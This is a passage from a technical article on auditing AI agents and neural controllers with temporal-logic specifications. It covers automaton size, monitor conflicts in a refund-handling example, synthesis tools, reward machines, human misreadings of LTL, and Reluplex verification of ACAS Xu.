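and the automaton only has to remember how far along the list the agent is, which takes n + 1 states.

| Tasks | States, any order | States, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, prove that these numbers are the minimum for Büchi automata on infinite traces, and their argument also works for NFAs on finite ones. For every set S of tasks, there is a session that completes the tasks in S first and the remaining tasks afterwards. If an automaton has fewer than 2ⁿ states, it must be in the same state after the first part of two of these sessions. It will then also accept a session that joins the first part of either one to the second part of the other. At least one of these two combined sessions leaves out a task, so the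 automaton accepts a session that it should reject. Nondeterminism therefore doesn't reduce the number of states needed here, although it did so exponentially for the approval-code rule.

Cichoń and colleagues also solve the cases in between, where a policy consists of several independent sequences of tasks. The minimum number of states is then the product of (length + 1) over all the sequences. Twenty tasks in one sequence need 21 states, two sequences of ten need 121, and ten sequences of two need 59,049. The size depends much more on how many sequences can progress independently than on how many tasks there are.

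A company could keep its automata small by requiring tasks to be done in a fixed order, but this would change the policy. An audit would then report sessions in which the agent returned the deposit before exporting the data, even if nobody minds that order.

For a server that never stops, a Büchi automaton needs only n + 1 states to express the policy "each of p₁, …, pₙ happens infinitely often". The automaton waits for p₁, then for p₂, and so on, and starts again after pₙ. While it waits for p₁ it can ignore p₃, because p₃ has to happen again later. This method doesn't work for finite sessions, where a task that the automaton ignored may never recur.

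These figures describe the smallest possible automata, and software doesn't always find them. For two sequences of three tasks the minimum is 16 states, but Cichoń and colleagues obtained 25 from the translator LTL2BA and 31 from the version of Spot that they tested. The way a formula is written can also greatly affect how long it takes to translate. They wrote "p holds 19 times in a row at some point, and so does q" both with nested "next" operators and as an equivalent list of positions. LTL2BA produced the same 400-state automaton for both, but took 0.11 seconds for the nested version and almost 15 hours for the list. Spot simplified the formulas first and took about four seconds for each.

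### Deciding whether all the rules can be met

Before using a set of rules, an auditor will want to know whether any trace satisfies all of them. When the rules are k DFAs, this is the intersection problem, and a program can solve it by searching their product automaton for a path from the start state to an accepting state. For a fixed k, such as two or three, the search takes polynomial time, but k appears in the exponent. In 1977 Dexter Kozen proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if k can be any number.

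The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can explore the product without storing it. The algorithm guesses a trace one step at a time and stores only each automaton's current state and a step count. If the automata accept a common trace, they accept one with fewer than nᵏ steps, because a shortest path never visits the same combined state twice. The list of states and the counter each take about k·log n bits. A standard result then removes the guessing but squares the memory required.

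The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE because small automata can jointly check the work of a computer. The trace can be a log of a computation that records, at each step, which memory cell the machine uses and the bits it reads and writes there. Each cell has its own automaton, which stores the cell's current bit and rejects the log if a recorded read differs from it. One more automaton checks that the steps follow the program and end in success. Each automaton is tiny, but together they accept only the correct log of a successful run. A fast method for the intersection problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem solvable in polynomial memory. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) gives a version of this construction in which a machine with n memory cells leads to roughly n automata, nearly all with about log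 n states.

PSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ. Wehar establishes a weaker bound that needs no such assumption. If n is the total length of the input, no algorithm can solve the intersection problem in time that grows more slowly than

`n² / (log³ n · (log log n)²)`

The proof combines two results. In 2014 Wehar showed that the problem requires memory almost proportional to n. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that any computation of t steps can be redone using only about √(t·log t) memory. If an algorithm solved the problem in far fewer than n² steps, Williams's method would turn it into one that uses less memory than Wehar proved necessary.

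Unconditional time bounds of this kind are rare for natural problems, but this one is far below the running time of known algorithms. It does not rule out an algorithm that checks a thousand rules in quadratic time. The evidence against such an algorithm depends on a conjecture Takumi Kasai and Shigeki Iwata made in 1985, that certain computations with little memory cannot run faster than the obvious method. Wehar shows that if this conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve the problem for k automata in time nᵏ⁻ᵋ, for any fixed k and any ε > 0.

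Chistikov and Rino reduce the number of transitions in the product itself, though only for NFAs. An NFA with n states can have up to n² transitions for one kind of step, and the product of two such automata can have n⁴. In their construction, the automata move in turn. One sets the next step, and the others then follow one after another. This takes on the order of n³ transitions. With 100 states each, the maximum falls from 100 million to about 2 million for each kind of step. The number of states stays at the same order of magnitude, and the construction doesn't help with DFAs, which already have only one transition per state for each kind of step.

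Chistikov and Rino also describe certificates that show the automata have no trace in common. If one automaton describes a system and the other describes forbidden behaviour, such a certificate proves that the system complies. An auditor could check it without repeating the developer's search, in about n^2.38 steps for two automata instead of n³. The faster check relies on matrix multiplication methods that are too slow at ordinary sizes, so the gain is theoretical for now.

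### Violations and conflicts

An auditor who only wants to know whether a session has broken a rule can run a separate monitor for each rule instead of building the product. This works because a session violates the policy exactly when it violates at least one rule, and ContrAgent's separate checkers rely on this. Ten monitors with three states each have 30 states in total, and the work at each step grows in proportion to the number of rules.

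Separate monitors miss conflicts between rules, however, as in the ticket-booking process. Such a conflict can also involve three rules at once, as in this refund case:

- Payout: a refund must eventually be issued, `F refund`.
- Approval: no refund before approval, `(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund`.
- Closing: no approval once the case is closed, `G (close → G ¬approve)`.

A session that approves the refund, issues it and closes the case satisfies all three, so a check before deployment finds nothing wrong. But suppose that the agent looks up the order, closes the case without an approval and then issues the refund. The monitors return these verdicts:

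| Step | Payout | Approval | Closing | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | violated for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | violated for now |
| close case | violated for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | violated for good |
| issue refund | satisfied for good | violated for good | satisfied for now | violated for good |

When the agent closes the case, the monitors that check each rule separately don't change their verdicts. A refund could still satisfy the payout rule, the approval rule holds as long as no refund goes out, and the closing rule holds as long as no approval arrives. But the three rules can no longer all be satisfied, because the refund needs approval and the closing rule forbids approval after the case is closed.

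The separate monitors eventually report a violation, but the rule they report as broken depends on what happens next. If the agent issues the refund anyway, it breaks the approval rule. If a supervisor approves late, that breaks the closing rule, and if the session ends without either, the payout rule fails. The agent made its mistake when it closed the case, so an auditor who reads only these reports would look for it in the wrong place.

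De Giacomo and colleagues detect such conflicts with a global monitor, an automaton for all the rules together. For the refund case, the product has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, and a session can reach six of them without breaking a rule. One of the six, "no refund yet, no approval, case closed", has no path to an accepting state, so the global monitor marks it in advance as permanently violated. The monitor can also list the events that would make the policy impossible to satisfy. Before an approval, these include "close case" as well as "issue refund", so a guard using this list could stop the agent from closing the case too early.

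The global monitor can keep the separate states and search forward from their current combination, without building the whole product beforehand. The implementation by De Giacomo and colleagues computes reachability this way as the session runs. But each search is still an intersection problem that starts from the current states, so the worst case remains just as hard.

Once a conflict has arisen, every continuation violates the policy, and a plain conjunction doesn't distinguish between better and worse continuations. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore allow rules about the status of other rules. For example, φ and ψ are in conflict when "φ and ψ" is permanently violated but neither φ nor ψ is on its own. The conflict ends as soon as one of the two is permanently violated. A priority rule can then require that φ be met if both can't be. If the approval rule had priority, the agent in the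 closed case would leave the refund unpaid. A compensation rule specifies what must happen after a violation. In their ticket-booking process, a customer who both cancels and collects the ticket must return it afterwards.

### Finding the rules that conflict

If a global monitor for forty rules reports that they can no longer all be met, someone still has to find out which rules conflict. They can look for a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of rules that no trace satisfies but that becomes satisfiable if any one rule is removed. If the conflict arises mid-session, they treat the events so far as fixed.

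The three refund rules form such a core once the agent has closed the case without approval. Without the payout rule, the session could end with no refund. Without the approval rule, the agent could issue the refund immediately, and without the closing rule, a late approval would allow the refund. Any two of the rules can be satisfied together, so a tool that compares rules two at a time would miss the conflict.

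A simple algorithm finds a core by trying to discard each rule once. If the remaining rules are still unsatisfiable without it, the algorithm discards the rule, and otherwise it keeps it. Forty rules require forty satisfiability tests, each of which can require a lot of computation. No rule in the resulting core is superfluous, but trying the rules in a different order might have led to a smaller core.

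A set of rules can also contain many cores. Suppose the company's refund policy and its staff manual each contain all three rules in different words. Any combination of one payout rule, one approval rule and one closing rule is a core, which makes eight cores. Changing the closing rule in the manual doesn't remove the conflict, because the policy still contains the same rule. A core therefore shows the company where to look, but an auditor should run the search again after every repair.

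### Building one program for many rules

An agent may be unable to guarantee rules that are jointly satisfiable. For example, a session with an approval followed by a refund satisfies both the payout rule and the approval rule, but the supervisor decides whether to approve. If the supervisor never does, the agent has to break one of the rules. It could guarantee the payout rule alone by issuing a refund at once, or the approval rule alone by never issuing one.

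Synthesis exposes this problem by finding that no program can guarantee both rules for everything the supervisor might do. It has to consider the rules together, because a choice that is safe for each rule separately can still make it impossible to guarantee both. Synthesis researchers have therefore measured how many rules their software can combine before it runs out of time or memory.

Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis*, took 20 basic LTL formulas from earlier work and combined up to ten at a time into random conjunctions. They replaced the variables with random ones from a pool of 100 to 500, and generated 50 formulas for each combination of length and pool size, or 4,500 in total. They then compiled the formulas into minimal DFAs with a limit of 120 seconds, using either Spot, which goes through a Büchi automaton, or MONA, which translates logical formulas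 over finite sequences into automata. Spot couldn't handle conjunctions of more than four formulas. MONA handled longer conjunctions and solved about twice as many cases at each pool size. The failures happened because the programs ran out of memory, so a longer time limit wouldn't have helped.

Both programs return the same minimal automaton, so the difference must come from the intermediate steps. MONA builds the automaton from the smallest subformulas upwards and minimises it at every stage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Spot's method handles conjunctions badly. Because there are so many variables to choose from, the formulas in a short conjunction also tend to share few of them, which leaves little for minimisation to remove. Rules about a single subject overlap much more, as in the example with ten approvals, so these experiments may be a harder test than a typical company policy would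 be.

*Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program, Lisa, that compiles each rule into its own minimal DFA. Lisa then repeatedly replaces the two smallest automata with their product and minimises the result. This keeps the intermediate automata small, but minimisation becomes slow as they grow. In most of the paper's tests, once the smaller of the two automata had more than 800 states or their product could exceed 2,500, Lisa stopped minimising and switched to symbolic DFAs, which encode states as strings of bits. Minimisation usually made an automaton only two or three times smaller, which saves just one or two bits in this form.

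The tests of Lisa used 454 formulas, of which 400 were random conjunctions and the rest described counters and games of Nim. Each run was limited to one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. The tests compared the full program with a version that never switches to the symbolic form and with the method based on MONA.

| Formulas solved | MONA-based | Lisa without symbolic form | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
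| all sizes | 307 | 338 | 372 |
| minimal DFA has at least 10,000 states | 48 | 60 | 74 |
| minimal DFA has at least 100,000 states | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| minimal DFA has at least 500,000 states | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The totals for Lisa include 21 formulas whose minimal DFA was too large to compute even in 24 hours. MONA was still the fastest for automata with fewer than 50,000 states. A version of Lisa that used the symbolic form from the start solved most of the random conjunctions but did poorly on the counters and games, which have more rules. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the number of products it had to form without minimisation. Their specifications had between 3 and 200 parts, but the full version of Lisa had to form only one to three products in symbolic form.

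They also compared Lisa with a method that never builds the product and solves the synthesis game over the separate automata. Compilation then takes much less computation, but the combinations of states reappear when the program searches for a winning strategy. On the counters, Lisa could now build automata so large that this search sometimes took more than 90% of the time.

More recently, *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of specification that makes this search easier, LTLf+ formulas that use only the quantifiers ∀ (every prefix) and ∃ (some prefix). A broken safety rule (∀) stays broken, and a completed task (∃) stays completed. With k rules, the product therefore divides into up to 2ᵏ regions according to which of these outcomes have occurred, and a session can never return to a region it has left. This lets an algorithm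 work backwards through the game in a number of operations proportional to the number of states. Such specifications are common, making up 25 of the 55 patterns in a widely used 1998 collection by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues.

They added their algorithms to LydiaSyft+, a 2025 program for synthesis from LTLf+, and ran it on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per formula. One version minimised each rule's automaton separately and then formed a symbolic product. The other also minimised the products, up to a threshold of 256 states, much as Lisa does. They report that their method is about as effective as synthesis for finite traces, and describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The algorithm that is fastest in theory needs a different representation of the transitions, and producing it was the main bottleneck.

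### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the current state of the environment and the agent's action. The task "visit all ten rooms" doesn't fit this assumption, because the reward for entering a room depends on which rooms the agent has already visited.

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, solve this with a finite automaton that reads propositions about each step and outputs a reward on each transition. Its state records the relevant part of the history. The agent then learns what to do for each pair of environment state and automaton state, which amounts to taking another product, this time of the specification and the environment.

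Fixing the order of tasks also reduces the number of pairs of robot position and machine state. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 by 100 squares and must visit ten rooms. If it may visit them in any order, the machine has 1,024 states, which gives 10,240,000 pairs. If the order is fixed, the machine has 11 states, which gives 110,000 pairs. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each pair, since it can take the position and machine state as input and generalise, but it still has to act well in every pair it meets. The machine also makes learning easier, because after each move the learner can work out what reward the same move would have earned in every other machine state and learn from all these cases at once.

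In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2023), Daniel Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one reward machine call another as a subroutine. Suppose the lowest machine tracks two deliveries, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Every machine has three states: none, one or both halves done. With 20 levels, 60 states specify 1,048,576 deliveries, whereas a single flat machine needs 1,048,577 states to count them. They prove that the size of an equivalent flat machine can grow exponentially with the number of levels. In their experiments, agents learned faster with a hierarchy than with the equivalent flat machine. The researchers could also learn some hierarchies from examples when learning the flat version was infeasible.

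The hierarchy shortens the description, but the agent still passes through just as many situations. Its position in the task combines its positions at all 20 levels, which gives more than a million possibilities. Learning becomes easier because the agent can reuse what it has learned about a subroutine each time a machine calls it. This works for tasks that repeat one after another. Ten separate tasks that can be done in any order have no repeated part to share, so a machine that tracks them still has to distinguish 1,024 cases.

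## Do people read short specifications correctly?

A short specification helps an auditor only if people can tell from it what a system may do. Researchers who work with temporal logic often claim that people can, but they rarely test this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such specifications as interpretable to humans, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

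### Judging a specification for a robot

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical conditions and time limits to LTL. In STL, `G[0,10] (x < 5)` means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10. Participants considered a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red agent. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's movements, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan satisfies it" or "invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses". They practised with feedback first and earned money for each correct answer.

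On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to get 50% right.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about invalid ones, which allow at least one losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor with this habit will tend to approve specifications that permit harm.

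Experience with formal methods helped only modestly (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Education also made a difference in the main analysis but not in a separate correlation.

The experiment found no effect on accuracy from participants' age or from the format of the specifications, which appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text but were no more accurate with it. Errors rose slightly with complexity, but not enough to show a detectable effect. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, so the study provides little evidence about much shorter or longer ones.

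A computer could have answered all of these questions, because "blue wins" is an exact condition and a program can search for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses. An auditor who compares a specification with a policy written in ordinary language has no such program. Siu and colleagues don't treat their percentages as estimates for real audits, because all the participants were new to the task.

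### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) used simpler tasks and participants who already knew some LTL. After a preliminary round, they tested 57 students in a logic course, 29 researchers, and 11 students from a later year who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
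|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants also judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, and the researchers attributed only 82 of 728 answers (about 11%) to a misconception. This task is much easier than the capture-the-flag task, where participants had to consider every trace that a formula allows. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

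The same few errors recurred in all groups. They are easy to make in a refund policy too.

The formula `G (refund → F confirm)` means that every refund eventually leads to a confirmation. Without the `G` ("always"), it applies only to the first step, so a session that starts with an order lookup satisfies it even if the agent later issues ten refunds and confirms none. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. In every group, each question received at least one answer with this error. When reading formulas, people more often made the opposite error and added an "always" that wasn't there.

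About half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 later students and two of the researchers read the strong "until" as a weak one, in which the second part never has to become true. They would accept a session without any approval under `¬refund U approve`. Others thought that the first part must become false when the second becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this mistake with "no cookie until the homework is done", which would then require the child to eat a cookie at the moment of finishing.

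**Nested operators.** Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula that says a light is on in exactly one state. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students wrote a formula of this form, shown here for refunds:

`F (refund ∧ X G ¬refund)`

The formula `F (refund ∧ X G ¬refund)` allows more than one refund, because `F` can skip all but the last one. The formula `¬refund U (refund ∧ X G ¬refund)` prevents this by applying the condition to the first refund. It is correct on infinite traces, but on finite ones it rejects a session that ends with its only refund, because `X` requires a next step. Replacing `X G ¬refund` with `¬X F refund` ("no later refund") fixes this. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) studies errors in both versions of the logic.

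### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A conditional rule also holds if its trigger never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after a low-battery signal:

`G (low → X charge)`

If a robot's battery never runs low, the robot satisfies the rule that it must charge when the battery is low, even with a broken charger. The verdict is correct, but it isn't evidence that the robot would charge when it needed to. Similarly, ten thousand customer-service sessions without a refund all satisfy "no refund before approval". If the software that detects refunds looks for the wrong tool name, the rule will appear to hold in every log, however many refunds the agent issues.

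One way to detect this is to replace the required part of the rule with "false" and run the check again. `G (refund → O approve)` then becomes `G ¬refund`. If a log satisfies this too, it contains no refunds, and the auditor has learned nothing about approvals. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues published a method for finding vacuous results in automated verification. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its writer misunderstood the logic. For example, the faulty formula for "exactly one refund" requires a refund to occur, so it does not hold vacuously in a session with two refunds.

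### Length is only one measure of difficulty

One of the formulas that Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate into English was

`G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))`

Eight answers described a light that blinks forever. But the light may stay off for any length of time, or forever, and has to alternate only after it first comes on. The formula has seven operators, exactly as many as one that requires four tasks in any order:

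| | `F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F d` | `G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))` |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and connectives | 7 | 7 |
| Temporal operators inside one another | 1 | 3 |
| Propositions | 4 | 1 |
| States of the smallest DFA | 16 | 2 |
| Meaning on finite traces | each of four things happens | red never comes on |

A reader can read the first formula one part at a time. In the second, each operator changes which step the next one refers to, and the reader has to follow several steps to see the consequences. On a finite trace, every red step requires another red step two steps later, which is impossible near the end, so the whole formula is equivalent to `G ¬red`.

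The formula that is harder to read has the smaller automaton. A reader can understand the easier formula without listing the 16 combinations of completed tasks that its automaton tracks, but must know what all four propositions mean.

### Teaching and notation

Short courses may not be enough to prevent these errors. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and even trained people fell back on habits from ordinary language.

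*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game meant to give people practice in reading temporal formulas. The player is a wizard whose spell cards carry the formulas. A table shows a trace of four runes, and each turn the player can switch up to two of them on or off. A spell works only if its formula is true at the current step. The first level uses only propositional logic, and later levels add operators about the past and then the future. The game doesn't translate the formulas into English, so players have to work them out.

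Bisping and colleagues haven't measured what players learn, though they suggest that a study might be worthwhile. They argue that anyone who finishes the game must have learned some temporal logic, but also say that a player can advance without understanding every card. The cards don't use "until" or "since", so players get no practice with the operator that half the students misread. The game also trains people to evaluate a formula on one visible trace, while an auditor has to think about traces that nobody has seen.

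*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring system that gives learners exercises based on the misconceptions from earlier studies and adapts to each learner's strengths and weaknesses.

Better notation can prevent some errors without any teaching. In the students' modelling language, the operator for the next step was called `after`, and some students wrote "red after not red", as they would in English. The software accepted this and silently inserted an "and" between the parts, which changed the formula's meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` for the later students, and their data suggest this helped. The board that maintains Alloy, the related modelling tool, also agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line.

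### Explanations and example traces

Another approach is to explain the verdict on a particular trace. Fionda and colleagues treat a trace as a list of facts, each stating that a proposition is true or false at a given step. They define two kinds of explanation:

- A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, whatever the other facts are.
- A *minimal change* is a smallest set of facts that would reverse the verdict if they were different.

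"Smallest" here means that every fact in the set is needed. Suppose an agent looks up an order, issues a refund and only then obtains approval. The only sufficient reason for the violation consists of three facts: no approval at step 1, no approval at step 2, and a refund at step 2. Each of the three minimal changes reverses one of these facts. In general, every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every minimal change.

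Sufficient reasons can also reveal vacuous satisfaction. If a three-step session contains no approval or refund, the only sufficient reason for the "satisfied" verdict is that no refund occurred at step 1, 2 or 3. An auditor can then see that the session never tested the approval rule.

Fionda and colleagues tested their program on 3,422 cases from six logs of real processes, such as travel expenses and the treatment of sepsis. It found a first sufficient reason in 0.09 seconds on average and a first minimal change in about one second. Within ten seconds, it found all the explanations in about 30% of cases. In those cases, the median number of sufficient reasons ranged from 12 to 177, depending on the log, and the median size of a minimal change ranged from 12 to 20 facts. Someone would have to choose which explanations to show an auditor. The experiments measured computing time and the number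 and size of explanations, so they don't show whether the explanations help people understand a specification.

Example traces can also help people choose between formulas. For "exactly one refund", a program could compare the faulty formula with the corrected one and produce a session that only one of them accepts, such as one with two refunds followed by a farewell. The auditor then only has to say whether the policy allows that session. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this idea into a method for people who can't write LTLf. The user labels traces as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it, and the method can start from millions of candidates.

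With this method, people judge individual sessions instead of writing formulas, a task in which even researchers made errors in 28% of answers. But one wrong label could eliminate the correct formula. Siu and colleagues propose two related remedies, which they haven't tested: showing example behaviour alongside a specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't just approve the only one they see.

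### Patterns and translation

Specification patterns avoid much of the difficulty by providing tested formulas for common rules. A user chooses "P precedes Q", enters "approval" and "refund", and the software supplies the operators. Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun compared patterns with LTL and an event-processing language in two experiments with 216 participants and found the patterns easiest to understand. A pattern also makes it hard to leave out an "always" by mistake. The user still has to choose the right pattern and decide whether one approval covers all later refunds.

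Language models can draft formulas for rules that don't fit a pattern. Their accuracy is hard to measure because one rule can have many correct formulas. A fair test checks whether the model's formula allows the same traces as a reference formula, instead of comparing the two as text. But people write the reference formulas, and they sometimes get them wrong too.

Translating each draft back into English for a reviewer, as ContrAgent does, can reveal obvious mistakes, such as a rule about the wrong tool. This check fails when the translation back repeats the error or cancels it out. Suppose the policy is "every refund leads to a confirmation", and the model drafts `refund → F confirm` without the "always". If the model then adds the missing "always" when translating back, it returns the original sentence and the reviewer sees a perfect match. Greenman and colleagues found that people tended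 to leave out "always" when writing formulas and to add it when reading them. A language model that has picked up both habits from human text would make the same two errors.

Even an accurate English translation of a formula can mislead readers. "No refund until approval" is natural English for `¬refund U approve`, but most people won't take it to mean that an approval has to happen. "An approval must occur, and no refund may come before it" is longer but much clearer. A program could also translate each operator with a fixed phrase, which would at least avoid relying on a model to infer what the writer meant. But the capture-the-flag experiment used a literal English translation of this kind, and it didn't make participants more accurate.

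A reviewer can find the missing "always" more reliably by testing the formula on a session with a known answer. For example, the policy forbids a session in which the agent looks up an order, issues a refund and ends the session without a confirmation, but the draft formula accepts it. The reviewer should take such test sessions from the policy or from people who apply it, because if the model that wrote the formula also writes the tests, it may misread the policy in the same way both times.

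## How is a short specification used to audit a neural controller?

A neural controller turns measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, into actions, such as a left turn. These measurements are numbers with a known meaning, so people can write short specifications about them. An auditor can try to prove that the controller meets a specification for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. The auditor can also search for a run that breaks the specification, which is called falsification, or use a shield, which watches the controller during operation and replaces actions that the specification forbids.

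### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers found that 45 small neural networks could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017).

The system uses seven quantities, two of which determine which of the 45 networks to use: the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory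 with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are continuous, so there are always untested cases between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties, each a few lines long, and tried to prove them. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

| Quantity | Condition |
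|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |
| **Requirement** | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

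The property needs no temporal operators because it concerns a single decision. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in under a second, and even a strong turn of 3° per second would come too late. The property therefore tests whether the network detects an obvious danger, not whether it prevents a collision.

Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a long time, so "clear of conflict" can be the right advice. An auditor who applied the property to all 45 networks would report violations that aren't faults.

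### Why a proof splits into cases

To prove property 3, a program looks for a counterexample, an input within the limits that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

The hidden units make this difficult. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z. It passes on z if z is positive, in which case the unit is called active, and otherwise passes on 0. If we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly find out whether they allow a counterexample. But different inputs activate different units, so a program may have to check every combination of active and inactive units. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

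A much smaller network shows how splitting helps. It has two hidden units and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit can output at most 1, so adding these limits shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting the range at x = 0 proves the property, because in each half one of the units always outputs 0, so the total is at most 1.

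Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, delays these splits as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. It lets their values be temporarily inconsistent and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, splitting on a unit only after correcting it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Checking property 3 on all 42 networks took 52,080 splits in total.

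| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, other conditions: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
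| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 proved | 28 hours |
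| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

The two violated properties led to different conclusions. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

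### Why the problem is NP-complete

Any method will probably need long searches for some networks. Katz and colleagues argue that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even when the property consists only of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translate a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not c" as 1 − c. If a clause has the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

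`1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))`

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise, so the results for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. A fast program for checking networks could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The network must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, but the published proof does this incorrectly. For each input x, it adds the expression `max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)`, with a very small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 gives 0, so it passes. If every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, so every formula would appear satisfiable. One fix is to require `x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0`, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a corrected proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single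 hidden layer.

### Verification tools since Reluplex

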